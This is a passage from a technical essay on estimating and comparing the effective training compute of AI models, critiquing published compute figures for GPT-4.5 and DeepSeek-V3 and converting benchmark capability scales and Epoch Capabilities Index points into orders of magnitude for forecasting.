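The conclusion about the frontier relies on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, 5,000 times their correct figure of 10^23.9 for Llama 2 70B. For large closed models they used estimates from Thompson's website, the only source they knew of, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain.

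If GPT-4.5 has the 4.5 trillion total parameters that the *Models Table* now lists, 10^27.6 FLOP implies about 150 trillion training tokens, more than ten times the number reported for GPT-4. The run would also have taken more than three years on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 less than two years after GPT-4. The hardware range above implies that GPT-4.5 took 150 to 670 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, or 2.2 to 2.8 OOMs more, while the published ratio implies 3.7 OOMs more.

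The error matters because the regression attributes the difference to the model. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, more than the whole rise, and offset this with a model effect of −1.3, which makes GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient. With 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the same β, compute contributes about 2.0, or four fifths of the rise, and the model effect shrinks to about −0.4. Compute remains the largest factor, but the other factors are no longer negligible.

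Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from Thompson's website and again found that compute dominates. In that version, the best recent model is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches 6ND only if N is the total of 685 billion parameters. N should be the 37 billion active parameters, which means DeepSeek-V3 took about 4 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not 80 times. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the rise in log-odds between the two models' scores, so this check doesn't support the main result. Using the total parameter count also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which probably helps explain its low developer effect.

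### How far to trust the efficiency factors

The factor of 7.5x is less stable than it looks. The period effect is already 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024, so by this measure there was no further progress in the nine months after that. The result also varies with the choice of models. Applying the same conversion to the coefficients published for each sample gives:

| Sample | Models | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress, first to last period |
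|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5x |
| Ten main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2x (not significant) |
| Main developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7x (not significant) |
| Main developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51x |

The row for large models is the most relevant to comparing frontier laboratories, but it has the worst data. Random errors in C flatten the estimated slope, and a flatter slope inflates every factor calculated from it. If the slope of 0.47 were nevertheless right, compute would account for just under half of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

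Benchmark tuning can also look like efficiency. A developer that trains on material resembling the test raises the score without improving the model in general, and this appears in the regression as a gain in compute. Results on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, suggest that this happens. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41x to 186x on that test, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. Tuning to the older MMLU might explain much of the shared progress, but tuning to MMLU-Pro itself can't, because most of the progress appears before that test came out in June 2024.

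Mertens and colleagues count teacher models among a company's proprietary techniques, so their developer effect includes distillation. The two companies with the highest factors both relied on it. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text from larger models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a main developer to reach 15% on the test, with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of what the first model to reach that score needed. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15B model and training the remainder with the larger model as teacher. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, training a 15B model takes 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 11 times the compute counted for Minitron.

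Many of the 809 entries aren't separate training runs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models, and a fine-tuned version usually has the same token count as its base. Much of the 41-fold spread may therefore come from fine-tuning and errors in C, as well as real differences in pre-training.

The study offers little help with the gap between Meta's 70B models and GPT-4. Its estimates imply that OpenAI is about 2.2 times as efficient as Meta, which would add 0.3 OOMs. But the standard error of OpenAI's effect alone corresponds to 0.9 OOMs, and the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't differ significantly from zero. A forecaster should leave the developer term out of the central estimate and widen the range instead. The study does show that adding half an OOM either way for unknown differences between laboratories isn't excessive.

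### Estimating an undisclosed model

A forecaster should first identify which training run the name refers to by checking whether the developer describes a new pre-training run or an upgrade of an existing model, and whether the product combines several models. It makes sense to look for parameters, tokens, hardware and costs only after that. The method behind a published estimate matters more than the number, and Epoch's list gives the method for each model.

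| Evidence | What it gives | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens from the developer | C | 0.1 to 0.2 OOMs |
| Number of chips and training time | C | 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs if both are known |
| Developer's statement about cost | C | About 0.5 OOMs either way |
| Comparison with another model ("40% of the compute of GPT-4") | A ratio | That of the other model |
| Price and speed | Rough total parameters, no tokens | A factor of 2 or more |
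| Benchmark scores | Something closer to effective compute | 0.3 OOMs on average, up to 0.7 |
| Name | Sometimes N | No limit |

A model's price is weak evidence of its training compute. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens at launch, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. If price is proportional to size and GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated from its speed and price, GPT-4.5 has 3 to 6 trillion. The *Models Table* figure of 4.5 trillion is therefore plausible, but the price doesn't show how many parameters are active or how long OpenAI trained the model, so the estimate of C could still be wrong by more than an OOM.

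If direct evidence of a model's training compute is missing, the forecaster should set bounds on it. The upper bound is the compute that the largest cluster the developer could have used would deliver over the longest plausible training time at 50% utilisation. This check would have ruled out 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5. A statement about the minimum cost or hardware gives a lower bound. A high benchmark score doesn't give one, because a better training recipe or a stronger teacher model could also have produced it. The forecaster should then calculate the gap using both ends of both models' ranges and report it as a range.

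Sometimes that range is too wide to be useful. GPT-4.5 took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The gap between the two models could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.0 OOMs, so a forecaster can't say with confidence which took more compute. But the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 is worth reporting, at 0.8 to 1.4 OOMs using Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4.

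A forecaster shouldn't give a number for physical compute if the only evidence is a name or a benchmark score, or if the model is a reasoning model whose post-training is undisclosed. Epoch AI leaves the compute column blank for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because the extra compute they use while answering breaks the relationship between score and training compute. If a model was distilled from an undisclosed teacher, a forecaster can still report the student's own compute, labelled as such, but shouldn't use it to calculate an efficiency gain.

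## Checking the gap against performance and using it in a forecast

A forecaster can check a calculated gap by estimating effective compute from test results. The forecaster fits the performance of several models that share one recipe against the logarithm of their training compute, then extends the line to another model's performance. The compute at that point is the other model's effective compute relative to that recipe, and it already includes balance and algorithmic progress.

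### From capability scores to OOMs

The calculation needs a performance scale that covers a wide range, because models soon outgrow any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds one by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on that scale, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

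Within a family of models that share a recipe, the paper assumes that capability is C = k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute. The slope k is 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Multiplying the average by ln(10), or 2.303, gives a gain of 0.39 units of capability for every tenfold increase in compute. The effective gap between two models is therefore

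gap in OOMs = (C₂ − C₁)/(2.303 × k).

| Step | Difference in capability | OOMs, average slope | OOMs, Llama 2 slope | OOMs, Llama 3.1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.05 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

For GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the forward calculation gives a gap of 2.0 OOMs, while the backward calculation gives 1.3. In the forward calculation, the hardware range implies 1.1 OOMs of physical compute, and two years of algorithmic progress at the usual 3x a year would add about 0.9. OpenAI's pre-training methods may have improved more slowly than the field's average, or the average slope may be too steep for models of this size. With the slope from Llama 3.1, the two results nearly agree. A forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, but the mismatch is a reason to report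 a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs instead of a single number.

The slope has to come from models with the same recipe. In the paper, fitting one line through all models with known compute raises k to 0.22, because later models had better methods as well as more compute and the slope includes the gains from both. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then shrink to 1.0 OOM. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports slopes for single tests that also combine the two effects. Ten times the compute goes with 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 17 more on MATH Level 5. Newer models also beat older ones that used the same compute, so these slopes are useful for describing the field but unsuitable for measuring effective compute.

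Even a slope from one family can overstate the gain from compute. For Llama 2, a step of 1 OOM in physical compute is about 1.26 OOMs in compute-optimal equivalents. The gain per OOM of equivalent compute is therefore about a fifth smaller than the published slope suggests, and the gaps in the table would be about a quarter larger. This effect should make the slope steepest for Llama 3.1, the most heavily overtrained family, but its slope is the shallowest of the three. The paper gives no explanation for this and treats the Llama 3.1 result as suspect.

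### Where the calculation breaks

Near a benchmark's ceiling, a small difference in score means a large difference in compute. With the slope of 0.79 log-odds per OOM that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.05 OOMs, while going from 97% to 98% takes 0.5. Errors in the test make this worse. If 3% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score 97%. A model that scores 96% has then solved almost every question with a correct key, and a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% would underestimate its effective compute by about 1.7 OOMs.

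Scores near the bottom are equally uninformative. Denain found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misinterpreted the question format.

Differences in post-training cause a more serious problem. o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, has a capability of 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5's 2.09. The formula therefore puts it 0.2 OOMs ahead of GPT-4.5, which had one of the largest pre-training runs of its time. The result fairly estimates how much compute the Llama recipe would need to match o1-mini on these tests, but we can infer almost nothing from it about o1-mini's own pre-training. The same applies to the 1.4 OOMs between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

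Comparing two individual models can also give absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by more than 200 million in a year.

### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, in human standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses human exam results as the performance scale. He takes the percentiles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached among human test-takers and converts them into standard deviations from the mean, assuming a normal distribution. One standard deviation is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. He uses the version of GPT-4 without image input because GPT-3.5 couldn't take images.

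| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics (US college admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced school mathematics) | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2, though the lead on the GRE verbal exam may be an underestimate because GPT-4 scored near the maximum.

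Greenblatt starts from estimates that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and cost about a twentieth as much per token at release. He infers that GPT-3.5 was roughly a tenth of the size and trained for about as long. Because a model that small would be overtrained, he puts the effective compute gap at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The Chinchilla formula supports this range. With the replication's coefficients, it gives a gap of 1.35 OOMs between GPT-4, using its reported figures, and a GPT-3.5 with a tenth of the active parameters and the same 13 trillion tokens.

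Dividing 1.2 standard deviations by 1 to 1.5 OOMs gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, which Greenblatt rounds to about one. His compute estimate doesn't separately account for better methods. If OpenAI's methods improved between the two models, the effective compute gap was wider and the gain per OOM was smaller.

Greenblatt describes the argument as more speculative than his usual work and gives the figure "huge error bars". He took standard deviations from exams taken by large populations and applied them within single professions, where the spread of ability may differ. The other evidence he considers gives very different values. On programming contests, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the previous one by about one standard deviation, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1. But the Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained about four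 standard deviations per OOM during training, and a comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests three to six. He gives the last two less weight because the AlphaGo Zero figure compares different moments of a single run, which can make progress look too fast, and the brain comparison depends on an assumption about how brain volume translates into compute.

### What the best models reach at a given compute

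A line through average scores mixes good post-training with bad. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate what the best post-trained models achieve at each level of pre-training compute. They combined about 5,000 published results with more than 2,000 evaluations of their own. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models at any given compute should fall below:

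attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log10(C)),

where C is the pre-training compute of the base model, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. They then fitted the curve to the models of one period and tested it on those of the next. If the curve holds, about 2% of the newer models should lie above it.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some early movement |
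| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is slightly more than it took to train Llama 2 70B, so the table also shows what good post-training could get from a model of that scale.

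This stability is weaker evidence against algorithmic progress than it seems, because the test periods after mid-2024 last only three months each. At 3x a year, three months of progress is worth about 0.12 OOMs, which this test could easily miss. Over longer spans, the same study finds large gains for models of a fixed size. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score of a 13B model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Some of that gain came from training on more text, which raises physical compute, rather than from better methods.

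The study also helps in choosing a test for the backward calculation. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the curve for post-trained ones, while on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they score far below it. Knowledge tests are therefore better for comparing pre-training runs, because post-training changes their scores less. Mathematics scores depend so much on post-training and release date that the same score can correspond to very different amounts of compute.

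### Can points on the Epoch Capabilities Index become OOMs?

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula but fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. The only inputs are benchmark scores, with no assumption about compute or release date. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about its level. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only comparisons between models are meaningful, not the absolute values.

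Epoch publishes no conversion between ECI points and OOMs, but the earlier paper's results give a rough one. On that paper's scale, GPT-5 is 0.68 or 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which of two Sonnet versions is used, and the same distance is 20 points on the ECI. The average Llama slope of 0.39 units per OOM then corresponds to 9 to 11 points per OOM. The slope differs between Llama families, which widens the range to 7 to 14 points.

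Time horizons give a similar result. The paper relates capability to METR's time horizon by

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

so an OOM of effective compute makes the horizon about four times longer, which is two doublings. Epoch's FAQ equates one doubling with roughly 5 points at the index's launch, which again gives about 10 points per OOM. The two calculations use much of the same data, so their agreement mainly shows that the arithmetic is consistent.

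The slope contributes more uncertainty than the scores do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 146.6 to 152.6. An error of three points in either direction is about 0.3 OOMs. Because the slope is uncertain, even an exact difference of 10 points between two models could be anything from 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs.

A single benchmark may separate models well only across a narrow range of effective compute. Epoch calculates that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. At the exchange rate of 10 ECI points per OOM, that range is a little more than 1 OOM for ARC-AGI and 3.5 OOMs for WeirdML.

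The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against treating equal differences in points as equal steps in capability. The logistic function sets the size of each step, making the distance from 27% to 50% one unit and from 27% to 88% three units. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well but would give different distances. The essay adds that benchmark designers aim their tests at current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

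The objection applies to the exchange rate and much less to effective compute itself. If the reference recipe has produced models both weaker and stronger than the one in question, a forecaster only has to find the compute at which the recipe matches that model's performance. Stretching or squeezing the performance scale moves the model and its reference equivalent together, so that compute barely changes. The scale's spacing matters once the forecaster has to extend the line beyond the strongest reference model, which is necessary when using Llama models to place GPT-5.

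### When the old recipe could never catch up

If a new training method produces abilities that the old recipe can't reach with any amount of compute, no number of OOMs can express the gap. Reasoning models make this a practical concern, because they account for every advance in the frontier on the Rosetta scale after October 2024.

A method can have a large effect without making the unit undefined. Suppose the new method changes the slope, so that capability is k₁ log10(F) + b₁ under the old recipe and k₂ log10(F) + b₂ under the new one. A model trained with F FLOP under the new recipe then has an effective compute E, relative to the old recipe, given by

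log10(E) = (k₂ log10(F) + b₂ − b₁)/k₁.

Each extra OOM of physical compute used with the new recipe adds k₂/k₁ OOMs of effective compute, where k₁ and k₂ are the old and new slopes. The effective-compute gap is finite, but its size depends on which recipe is the reference. Suppose the new slope is twice the old one and the two recipes perform equally at 10^20 FLOP. A new-recipe model trained with 10^25 FLOP then matches an old-recipe model trained with 10^30, so measured in old-recipe compute, it is 5 OOMs above an old-recipe model that also used 10^25. But the new recipe needs 10^22.5 FLOP to match that older model, so the gap between the same two models is 2.5 OOMs when measured in new-recipe compute.

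One way to keep the number finite is therefore to measure from the newer recipe, by asking how little compute it needs to reproduce the old model. Developers can test this with small runs. Another option is to compare each recipe only with its immediate predecessor, at performance levels that both can reach, and add up the steps. As the example shows, the total then depends on the levels chosen, so the forecaster should state them. Neither approach helps with a task that no older model can do at all. Reporting that new ability separately is more informative than adding an invented number of OOMs.

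Tadepalli gives a reason to keep efficiency and capability separate even when the OOMs are defined. In his model of AI research, efficiency is the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. With capability fixed, even unlimited efficiency can't raise research output above a ceiling, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. He uses "effective compute" for the compute that runs AI researchers, so his argument is about extra copies of a model and doesn't address how much a larger training run would add. Still, a forecaster who projects 3 OOMs of software progress should say whether that progress means running more copies on the same compute or training a better model.

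### From OOMs to a forecast

To use the gap in a forecast, one multiplies the expected growth in effective compute by a slope measured on the outcome of interest. The earlier trends in physical compute and algorithms add up to about 1.1 OOMs a year, and Greenblatt uses 1.2. At 0.39 units per OOM, 1.1 OOMs would raise capability by 0.43 units a year. The measured rise at the frontier is 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which corresponds to 1.4 OOMs at the same slope. Better post-training or a slight underestimate of the slope could explain the difference.

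Converting to time horizons magnifies small differences like this. A rise of 0.43 units a year lengthens the horizon about 23-fold in two years, compared with about 58-fold for a rise of 0.55. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates its trend to October 2028 and gets a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The same method would have slightly underestimated progress in the year after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

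Greenblatt's forecast extrapolates much further beyond the data. He expects about 6 OOMs of software progress in the first year after AI takes over AI research. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, that would add 7.2 standard deviations of ability, along with more and faster copies of the AI. The slope rests largely on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which covers at most 1.5 OOMs and lies entirely within the human range. He warns that returns might diminish soon after AI passes the best people.

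Companies have also used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, called for new testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Fourfold is 0.6 OOMs, or about 6 ECI points at the rough rate above. An outsider could hardly tell from public scores whether a model had crossed this threshold, because the uncertainty in the slope alone means a fourfold increase could be anything from 4 to 8 points. A developer can do better because it knows its own compute and can train small models with both recipes. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic also measured capability directly when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, using the same type of index to combine internal and public benchmarks.
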